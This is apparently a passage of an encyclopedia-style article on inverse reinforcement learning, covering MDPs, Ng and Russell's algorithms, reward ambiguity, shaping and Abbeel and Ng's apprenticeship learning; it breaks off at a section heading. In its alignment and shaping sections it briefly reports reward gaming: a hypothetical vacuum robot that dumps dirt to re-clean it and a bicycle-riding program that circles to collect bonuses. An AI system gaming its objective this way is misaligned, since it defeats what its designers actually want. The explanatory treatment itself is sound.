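# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: From Robotics to AI Safety

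## Rewards, policies and the problem of working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a taxi driver, a foraging bee, a helicopter pilot or another program. IRL represents the goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. The agent supposedly maximises the total of these numbers over time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. Over the following decade, roboticists and route-planning researchers turned it into practical tools. In the 2010s, researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI took it up as a possible way for machines to learn human values. IRL is the reverse of an older problem, reinforcement learning.

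### The forward problem

Reinforcement learning, the older problem, is how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible by acting and observing the results. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. States are the situations the agent can be in. A driver's state might include the car's position, its speed and the positions of nearby cars. Actions are what the agent can do in each state. Transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of a state and an action. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of rewards further in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by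 0.81. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect by starting there and following π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

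Solving an MDP means finding an optimal policy, one whose value no other policy beats from any state.

A very small task shows all of this at work. There are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which do what their names suggest without fail. Each step in A pays 0 and each step in B pays 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that starts in B and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that starts in A and switches gets nothing on the first step and is in B on the next, so A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Only four policies assign one fixed action to each state, and none of the others does better:

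| Action in A | Action in B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch | stay | 9 | 10 |
| stay | stay | 0 | 10 |
| switch | switch | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| stay | switch | 0 | 1 |

Reward and value are easy to confuse. A pays nothing and is still worth 9, because B is one step away.

Realistic tasks have far too many policies to list, so a computer calculates the values directly. In value iteration, it starts with a value of 0 for both states, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with that state's reward plus 0.9 times the highest value among the states reachable from it in one step. The values of A and B become 0 and 1, then 0.9 and 1.9, then 1.71 and 2.71, and approach 9 and 10. The best policy is then to take, in each state, the action that leads to the higher value.

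Reward functions have limits even before anyone tries to infer them from behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks a Markov reward function can express, where a task might be a set of acceptable behaviours or a ranking of behaviours from better to worse. Many can be expressed this way, but they proved that some tasks of each type cannot.

### The inverse problem

An observer knows the two states, the effects of stay and switch, and the discount factor, but not the rewards. The observer sees the agent switch from A to B and then remain in B until the observation ends. To look for the reward function, the observer can propose candidates and solve the forward problem for each. A reward of 1 in A and 0 in B fails, since an agent with that reward would never have left A. A reward of 0 in A and 1 in B fits the behaviour, but so do many others.

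Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the general problem in the same terms. The goal is to find the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions by someone performing the task), given an MDP whose reward function is missing. Behaviour is evidence about a reward only if we assume some account of how the reward produces the behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model. The simplest model is that the demonstrator acts optimally, and other common ones allow for some randomness in the choices. Every IRL algorithm has to be based on one of these models or a new one.

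Most algorithms run a loop, which the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) outlines. The algorithm adjusts its current guess at the reward, finds a policy that does well under that guess, and repeats until the guess settles. Methods differ mainly in how they adjust the reward. In all of them, each pass through the loop requires at least some work on a forward problem, which can take a lot of computation by itself.

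### Why not just copy the actions?

An engineer who only wants a robot to do what an expert does can train it to imitate the expert directly, without inferring a reward. This method is called behavioural cloning. The engineer collects pairs of states and expert actions, chooses a model such as a neural network, and trains it to predict the action from the state, much as one trains a model to label photographs.

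A well-known weakness of cloning is that the copy's small errors carry it into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and so makes more errors. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy called DAgger, which lets the copy act, has the expert give the right action for each state the copy reached, and retrains the copy on those answers. This reduces the drift without inferring a reward, so drift alone is not a reason to infer rewards.

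The better argument for learning rewards is that they can still guide a robot when its situation changes. The textbook's example is a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never used. A robot that has learned to favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets it has no examples of. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

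The two-state task both supports this claim and shows its limits. Suppose someone rewires the controls so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it where it is. A clone of the old behaviour presses "switch" in A and stays there forever, receiving no reward. A planner given the reward, 1 in B and 0 in A, learns the new controls and moves to B, so the value of A is again 9. But the observer could have inferred a different reward: 1 for pressing "switch" in A and 1 for pressing "stay" in B. That reward explains the behaviour perfectly under the old controls, but a planner using it under the new ones stays stuck in A, just like the clone.

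Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same thing at a larger scale. They trained on a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They compared their method with GAIL, an imitation method that is more elaborate than cloning but also produces a policy and no usable reward. On the damaged ant, the GAIL policy scored −58.8 and did not move forward. A new policy, trained from scratch on the reward their own method had inferred, scored 130.3. The ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. This was still well below the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward. The inferred reward carried over only when it depended on the state alone; when it could also depend on actions, it mostly encouraged the old movements. On an undamaged ant, where nothing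 had changed since the demonstrations, GAIL did better, scoring 1,358.7 against 1,238.6 for their method.

Later theory has made the claim about transfer conditional. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarantees transfer to any new dynamics if the learner sees at least two experts who share a reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the conditions under which the expert performs, as a robotics laboratory might vary the weight or friction of an object between demonstrations. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to reach an equally transferable reward.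 Its main guarantees assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is built from features the learner already knows. These assumptions are often reasonable in a laboratory, but it is unclear whether they hold even approximately for a person's values.

### Three things to want from a reward function

People have put this mathematics to three uses, and they differ in how much it matters whether the inferred reward is the true one.

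One use of IRL is to explain or predict behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed finding the reward that a natural system is optimising, and biologists have since used IRL to study how animals behave. Arora and Doshi list predicting taxi routes and pedestrians' movements among the engineering applications. For forecasting, the inferred reward only needs to produce good predictions, even if it doesn't match what the driver or pedestrian cares about.

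Another aim is to reproduce a skill. The best-known case is helicopter flight, where engineers recorded an expert operator, inferred preferences over 24 features of the flight, and used the resulting reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Here too, the algorithm does not need to recover the expert's true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that its algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's level as measured by that reward, even if the reward remains unknown.

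The remaining use is to learn what someone wants in order to act for them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write that inferred preferences need only help with imitation when imitation is the goal, but that when the goal is to understand a person's preferences, it is crucial that they capture the person's true intentions. This matters because a machine acting on someone's behalf will have abilities the person lacks and will meet situations for which the person gave no demonstration. A mistaken reward can pass every test on the recorded behaviour and still fail in those situations, as the one that rewarded button presses did. It is also harder to check than a helicopter policy, which crashes if it is bad, because nobody can look up a person's true reward function and compare.

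The main shift in the history of IRL was from prediction and skill to this more demanding aim, and the people who made it were mostly thinking about alignment. AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue what the people it acts for, or humanity at large, actually want. They worry about hand-written objectives because a capable system optimises the objective as written, even where it omits something people want. For example, a vacuum robot that earns a point for each bit of dirt it cleans up scores highest by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

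Engineers knew that rewards are hard to write by hand well before this became a safety argument. Arora and Doshi try to write one for a car merging onto a motorway, giving +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that does the opposite. This covers one part of a good merge but omits the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition needs a weight against all the others. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats the hand-written reward only as evidence of what its designer meant. If writing the objective down is so unreliable, an obvious alternative is to infer it from what people do.

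### From 1998 to 2026

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on machine learning theory. The first algorithms followed in 2000 and apprenticeship learning in 2004. Researchers then turned to demonstrators who make mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) replaced the single best reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised a probabilistic method for noisy records of real driving. The full account of the helicopter work appeared in 2010.

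Between 2011 and 2016, learning human values became a named research problem, and in 2016 Russell and several colleagues at Berkeley recast IRL as a game in which a machine helps a person whose reward it does not know. Objections soon followed, including 2018 results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a person's reward and departures from rationality cannot both be learned from behaviour alone. Meanwhile, AI developers were coming to rely on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, and by 2022 they were using these judgements to fine-tune chatbots.

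Work on IRL continued in robotics, where it had first proved useful. The October 2026 version of the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues presents IRL and behavioural cloning as the two main ways for a robot to learn from demonstrations. Villin and colleagues' work on transferable rewards followed in November.

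## The original problem, 1998 to 2000, and why it has no unique answer

By the late 1990s, researchers were using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn. IRL began when Russell asked whether the model was a good one. Testing it requires knowing what reward an animal is maximising, if it is maximising one at all. Unlike a programmer, who can look up a program's reward function, a biologist has to infer a bee's from the flowers it visits. The bee may care only about nectar, or it may weigh nectar against flight distance and the danger from predators.

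The work Russell cited in 1998 included models of foraging bees and birdsong, and two studies of horses' gaits. One horse study examined how much energy each gait uses, and the other a mechanical trigger for the change from trot to gallop. Someone who sees a horse start to gallop therefore has at least two candidates for what it is minimizing. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell suggested that IRL could help build computational models of humans and animals, which are difficult to specify by hand. He connected IRL to the safety of advanced AI only later.

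Russell also cited economists who had worked on nearly the same problem. In 1978 Thomas Sargent had estimated firms' demand for labour from their decisions over time, and in 1994 John Rust had asked whether people behave as the theory of optimal sequential decisions says they should. Both built on the older idea of revealed preference, that people's choices are evidence of their preferences. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences usually deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences. Sequences are harder to interpret because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the later states it leads to.

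Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem back to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the cost function it minimises. He considered quadratic costs. A heating controller, for example, might minimise the squared error in temperature plus some multiple of the squared fuel use, and an observer would try to infer that multiple from the controller's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also explain why economists wanted the true rewards and not just a good fit to past behaviour. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the response.

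### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) characterised the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. In the basic case, there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, the agent is exactly optimal, and the observer knows the dynamics and the agent's whole policy.

The derivation is short. In each state, call the action the agent takes a₁. Put the transition probabilities for a₁ into a matrix P_a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and do the same for every other action a. Write the unknown rewards as a column R. The value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads:

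$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, and each of its entries is the expected discounted number of visits the agent makes to one state after starting in another. Multiplying the inverse by the rewards gives the values.

The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows, the current state's reward drops out of this comparison because the agent receives it whatever it does. What remains is P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every state, and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

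$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every other action } a$$

The first bracket is how where the agent goes next changes if it takes a₁ instead of a, and the rest is the value of going there.

In the two-state task of the previous section, the agent switches from A to B and then stays. So a₁ is whichever action leads to B, and the alternative leads to A. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives A a value of R(A) + 9R(B) and B a value of 10R(B). Going to B must be at least as good as going to A, so 10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), which simplifies to

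$$R(B) \ge R(A)$$

An observer can infer only this condition from the behaviour. Rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfy it, as do −100 and −99, or 0 and a million. So does 0 in both states, because going to B and staying there is then as good as any other policy. In any task, an all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it always fits the behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

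### Choosing one reward from the many that fit

Ng and Russell's answer was to add a preference for some explanations over others. They looked for a reward under which the observed policy is not just optimal but clearly better than the alternatives, and they also preferred rewards that are small and mostly zero. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting objective as

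$$\max_{R} \;\sum_{s} \left( \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda |R(s)| \right)$$

where P_a(s) is the row of the matrix for state s. The first term is the margin, the gap between the agent's action and the next best one. The second is an L1 penalty, which subtracts λ times the size of each reward and tends to push many of them to exactly zero. The optimality condition still has to hold, and a cap on the size of the rewards stops the margin from growing without limit. Everything here is linear or easy to rewrite in linear form, so a standard method called linear programming solves it efficiently.

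In the two-state task, the margin is R(B) − R(A) in both states. If the cap is 1 and λ is below 2, the best reward is −1 in A and 1 in B. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the best reward is zero in both states, which is the degenerate solution that the margin was supposed to exclude. The data are the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of λ determines the answer.

This linear program for a table of states was the first of Ng and Russell's three algorithms. The second handles very large or infinite state spaces by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

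$$R(s) = \alpha_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d\phi_d(s)$$

For a car, one feature might be its speed. The algorithm then has to find only the weights α. It checks the optimality condition at a sample of states because it can't check infinitely many.

Their third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories, which are usually all that an observer of a human expert has. As The Gradient describes it, the algorithm starts with one random policy and estimates the value of that policy and of the expert's by averaging over many trials. It then picks the weights that make the expert look best compared with the policies it has so far, finds an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats.

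Ng and Russell tried these methods on three small simulated problems: a five-by-five grid with a reward in a single corner square, a continuous version of that grid, and the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. On the five-by-five grid, a heavier penalty produced a simpler reward function, which suited the problem because the true reward was also zero almost everywhere. A bee's reward may not be so sparse, and then the same preference for simple rewards would lead the algorithm away from it.

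### Reward shaping

A year before the first IRL algorithms, Ng and Russell described another way in which different rewards can produce the same behaviour, in a paper on reward shaping, the common practice of adding extra rewards to help a program learn faster. The extra rewards can backfire. In one experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in circles to keep collecting the bonus.

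Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which extra rewards are safe. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the agent's discounted rewards are added up, the potential of each state it passes through appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent can't change, so riding in a circle gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can lead to a policy that is optimal for the new reward but suboptimal for the old one.

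This helps a designer, but for an observer it means that every reward function has infinitely many shaped versions that lead to the same optimal behaviour. One example is the reward from the previous section that gave 1 for pressing "switch" in A and 1 for pressing "stay" in B, and left a planner stuck in A after someone rewired the controls. It comes from adding shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10/9 to a reward of 0 in A and 10/9 in B, which is the original reward in slightly different units. Moving from A to B then earns a reward of 0.9 × 10/9 = 1, staying in B also earns 1, and the other two moves earn 0.

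If the shaped reward is attached to moves between states, it still works after the rewiring, because moving from A to B gives a reward of 1 whichever button causes it. It fails only if the observer has recorded it as a reward for pressing particular buttons. Shaping also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, adding shaping with Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0 to the original reward of 0 and 1 does not change the best policy, which is to go to B and stay. But if a planner uses the same shaped reward with γ = 0.5, its best policy is to leave B and stay in A, the opposite of the best policy under the original reward. Skalse and Abate proved that, except in trivial environments, if an inference method cannot tell shaped rewards apart at one discount factor, then at any other discount factor some of the rewards it cannot distinguish have different optimal policies.

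### Which ambiguities matter

Some of this ambiguity is not worth removing. In the two-state task, every reward with R(B) above R(A) is the original reward multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. An optimal planner acts the same way under all these rewards. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity representational. They proved that when rewards depend only on the state, two rewards lead to the same optimal behavior in every possible environment only if they differ by such a scaling and shift.

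Adding a third state allows a more serious kind of ambiguity. Suppose the agent can move from any of A, B and C to any other, and it always goes to B and stays. Its behaviour shows that B is at least as good as A and C, but not which of those two it prefers. This matters only if B becomes unavailable, because a machine acting for the agent must then choose between A and C, and the inferred reward may rank them wrongly. Amin and Singh call this experimental ambiguity, because a different experiment could resolve it.

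Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a general test. They worked out which changes to a reward leave each type of data the same, and which changes leave each later use of the reward the same. Ambiguity in the data is a problem only if it includes changes that affect the intended use. The table applies this test to the examples above, for a planner that acts optimally in a task that never ends. (If the agent can end the task early, even adding a constant matters, since a bonus for every step is a reason to keep going.)

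| What the behaviour leaves open | Same task | New dynamics | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the reward is the same everywhere | gives no guidance | gives no guidance | gives no guidance |
| Units and starting point of the scale | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Shaping, as a reward for moves between states | harmless | harmless | can mislead |
| Shaping, as a reward for particular actions | harmless | can mislead | can mislead |
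| Ranking of options the agent passed over | harmless | can mislead | can mislead |

### Changing the environment to learn more

One remedy for the ambiguity of watching an agent in a single environment is to watch it in several. Amin and Singh first imagined an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will. The experimenter takes two states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other, as in the two-state task, and its choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment can compare many pairs, so a knockout tournament quickly finds the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies on the scale from worst to best.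 The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange a person's world this freely. In their more realistic setting, the experimenter can only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. An agent that always heads for square x might also value some square y along the way, but an observer can't tell in an open maze. Walls that make x distant and leave y close can reveal whether it does. In their illustration, the agent goes to y instead once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The algorithm picks each new maze to maximize the number of remaining candidate rewards it is guaranteed to rule out. It rules out almost as many as the best possible strategy would, using only slightly more mazes.

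*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) dropped the assumption that the learner picks the experiments, and mentioned AI safety as one reason for studying the problem. It split the reward into a part specific to each task, such as completing a parallel park, which is given to the machine, and a part shared by every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars, which the machine has to learn. The machine proposes a policy for each new task, and the person gives a demonstration only if that policy is worse than their own by more than a tolerated loss ε. Even if an adversary picks the tasks, the number of demonstrations needed is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown quantities in the reward. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε).

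This guarantee is attractive because the machine can become useful without first identifying the reward. But each surprise is a mistake in a real task, and the bound does not limit how much damage one mistake can do. The guarantee also requires a person who notices every serious mistake and can then demonstrate the best policy.

### Learning from agents that are not perfectly consistent

A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which action is best, but if an agent sometimes takes a worse action, an observer can also learn how much better the best one is from how often the agent takes each. Cao and colleagues studied agents whose choices become more random as the options get closer in value. In the two-state task, with γ at 0.9 and the amount of randomness set to 1, such an agent heads for B about 71% of the time if R(B) exceeds R(A) by 1, and about 86% of the time if the difference is 2. An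 observer who knows the amount of randomness, and knows that only states carry reward, can calculate the difference from the percentage.

If actions can carry rewards too, much of the ambiguity returns. Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards that fit such a policy π are exactly

$$R(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where τ is the amount of randomness, P gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of the state. The terms in v are shaping again, averaged over the possible next states. Counting gives the same result: with n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n of them free. The policy alone cannot separate what an action pays now from the value of where it leads.

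Observing a second agent can distinguish between rewards that explain the first agent's behavior equally well. If two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or act under sufficiently different dynamics, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a matrix test for whether a set of experts is varied enough to do this. It also shows that data from several experts can sometimes be enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even when the reward remains uncertain.

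*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) examines what one agent's behaviour can reveal about its reward when the task lasts a fixed number of steps. If the agent always starts in the same place and its actions have certain outcomes, its behaviour reveals how it values whole trajectories relative to one another. Working out the reward for each action also requires sufficiently varied trajectories. If the agent's path always alternates between two groups of states, for example, a bonus in one group and a matching deduction in the other cancel out, and no amount of data will reveal them. Chance can also hide a reward. In one of the paper's examples, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, so the agent acts at random even though one state has a much higher reward than the others.

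These theorems require the observer to know a lot already. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), the experts share a reward but the observer doesn't know their discount factors. In a toy task with two experts, the researchers found a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. The theorems also assume that the agent is either optimal or random in a known way, and unknown errors in a person's reasoning make the reward more ambiguous still.

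Some researchers have stopped trying to single out one reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations and leave the choice among them for later. This works best in small tasks. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that the theory of these sets had not covered large or continuous state spaces, such as those in driving and helicopter flight, and proposes a framework that covers them.

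Anyone who wants to act on the result still has to choose a reward, and rewards that fit the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes using a centroid, a kind of average of the rewards that fit. In the two-state task, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, a plain average is −1/3 in A and 1/3 in B, which sends the agent to B as it should. If a third state, C, is added, the average gives A and C the same reward, so a planner that could no longer reach B would have no basis for choosing between them.

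## Apprenticeship learning: performing like an expert without recovering the reward

A robot can learn to drive well without anyone deciding which of the many rewards that fit a good driver's behaviour is the true one. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng at Stanford University aimed only to perform about as well as the expert under the true reward, without trying to recover it. They called this task apprenticeship learning and used IRL as one step in it.

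Abbeel and Ng's main example was highway driving. They could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the right weights for following distance, speed, lane changes and everything else a driver trades off. In a footnote, they suggested that the true reward of driving is "perhaps, our 'personal happiness'", which nobody knows how to calculate from the positions and speeds of cars.

### Feature expectations

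Abbeel and Ng assumed, as Ng and Russell had in their second algorithm, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so no step can pay more than 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

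Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ(π).

In the three-state task from the previous section, the agent starts in A, can move to any of A, B and C, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each state has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. An expert who goes to B and stays spends one step in A and then 0.9 × 10 = 9 discounted steps in B, so its feature expectations are (1, 9, 0). An agent that never leaves A has (10, 0, 0). An observer can estimate a human expert's feature expectations by averaging over recorded demonstrations.

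Now suppose that some policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any permitted weights w, the difference between the two policies' values is

$$\begin{aligned} |V(\pi_E) - V(\tilde\pi)| &= |w \cdot \mu_E - w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi)| \\ &\le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu_E - \mu(\tilde\pi)\|_2 \\ &\le 1 \cdot \varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The third uses the limit on the weights. The argument doesn't require knowing w, so a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations does about as well as the expert under every reward that is linear in the features, including the true reward. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the policy is compared only with what the expert achieves.

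### Guess the weights, solve, repeat

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng used much the same loop as Ng and Russell's third algorithm. Starting from any policy, each round picks the weights that most favour the expert over the policies found so far, solves the forward problem for those weights and adds the result to the list. The margin, t, is how far the expert outperforms even the best policy on the list, and the algorithm stops once t is no more than ε. To choose the weights, which is the IRL step, it solves

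$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \; \min_{j} \; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu^{(j)})$$

where μ⁽ʲ⁾ belongs to the j-th policy on the list. This is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, performs when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap.

In the three-state task, suppose the starting policy stays in A. The expert's feature expectations differ from that policy's by (−9, 9, 0), so the widest margin comes from weights of about −0.71 for A, 0.71 for B and 0 for C. The best policy for those weights goes to B and stays. This matches the expert exactly, so t falls to zero and the algorithm stops. If the starting policy had instead gone to C and stayed, the weights would have been 0, 0.71 and −0.71, and the algorithm would have found the same policy. Both runs perform perfectly, but the first ranks C above A and the second ranks A above C, only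 because of the arbitrary choice of starting policy. Abbeel and Ng concede that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

The algorithm returns its whole list of policies. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. The designer can test the policies and pick one. With k features, a small extra calculation limits the list to at most k + 1 policies. Alternatively, the computer can draw one policy at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that the average feature expectations are close to the expert's. This mixture matches the expert only on average, so it could imitate a driver who is fairly careful on every trip by being very careful on most trips and reckless on the rest.

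Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version, the projection method, which replaces the search for the best weights with a geometric calculation. It tracks a single point, which starts at the feature expectations of the initial policy, and uses the vector from that point to the expert's feature expectations as the weights. After solving the forward problem, it draws a line from the point to the new policy's feature expectations and moves the point to the place on that line nearest the expert's. In their tests, this version converged slightly faster.

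### How many demonstrations the guarantee needs

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems about both versions. One guarantees that the algorithm stops, after a number of iterations of at most the order of

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2} \, \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

The other deals with the fact that an observer has only a sample of the expert's behaviour. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy falls short of the expert by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

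$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \, \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. The proof applies it to each feature separately, then requires all k estimates to be accurate at once.

With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 30/0.01 = 3,000 and the natural logarithm of 600 is about 6.4, so the theorem's bound is about 19,200 demonstrations. An ε of 1 is not especially strict, since it lets the apprentice fall short by a tenth of the maximum total reward of 10. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment also had 15 features, but they used a single two-minute demonstration for each driving style.

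Later researchers found the same gap elsewhere. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) tested a tighter version of Abbeel and Ng's bound on small grids with eight features. After one demonstration, it guaranteed only that the apprentice would lose at most 142.59, in a task where no policy can lose more than 10. Their own bound, which concentrates on rewards that are likely given the demonstration, was 0.94, a level the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach. On another set of grids, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations to guarantee a normalised loss of at most 0.1, and 64,963 for a loss of at most 0.5.

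The theorem explains why matching features is a sensible aim, but not why one short demonstration was enough. This is probably partly because the proof covers the worst case and counts a whole trajectory as one sample, whereas two minutes of driving contain many separate encounters with other cars. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a later, related family of imitation methods that can match an expert after one demonstration. For a class of tasks modelled on simulated walking and running, they proved that the gap between learner and expert stays bounded however long the task lasts.

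Abbeel and Ng also assumed that the learner knows the dynamics. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that imitates from features alone while exploring its environment. The amounts of expert data and trial data it needs both grow in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires four times as much of each. No earlier method for that setting had achieved this rate for both.

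### Grids and driving styles

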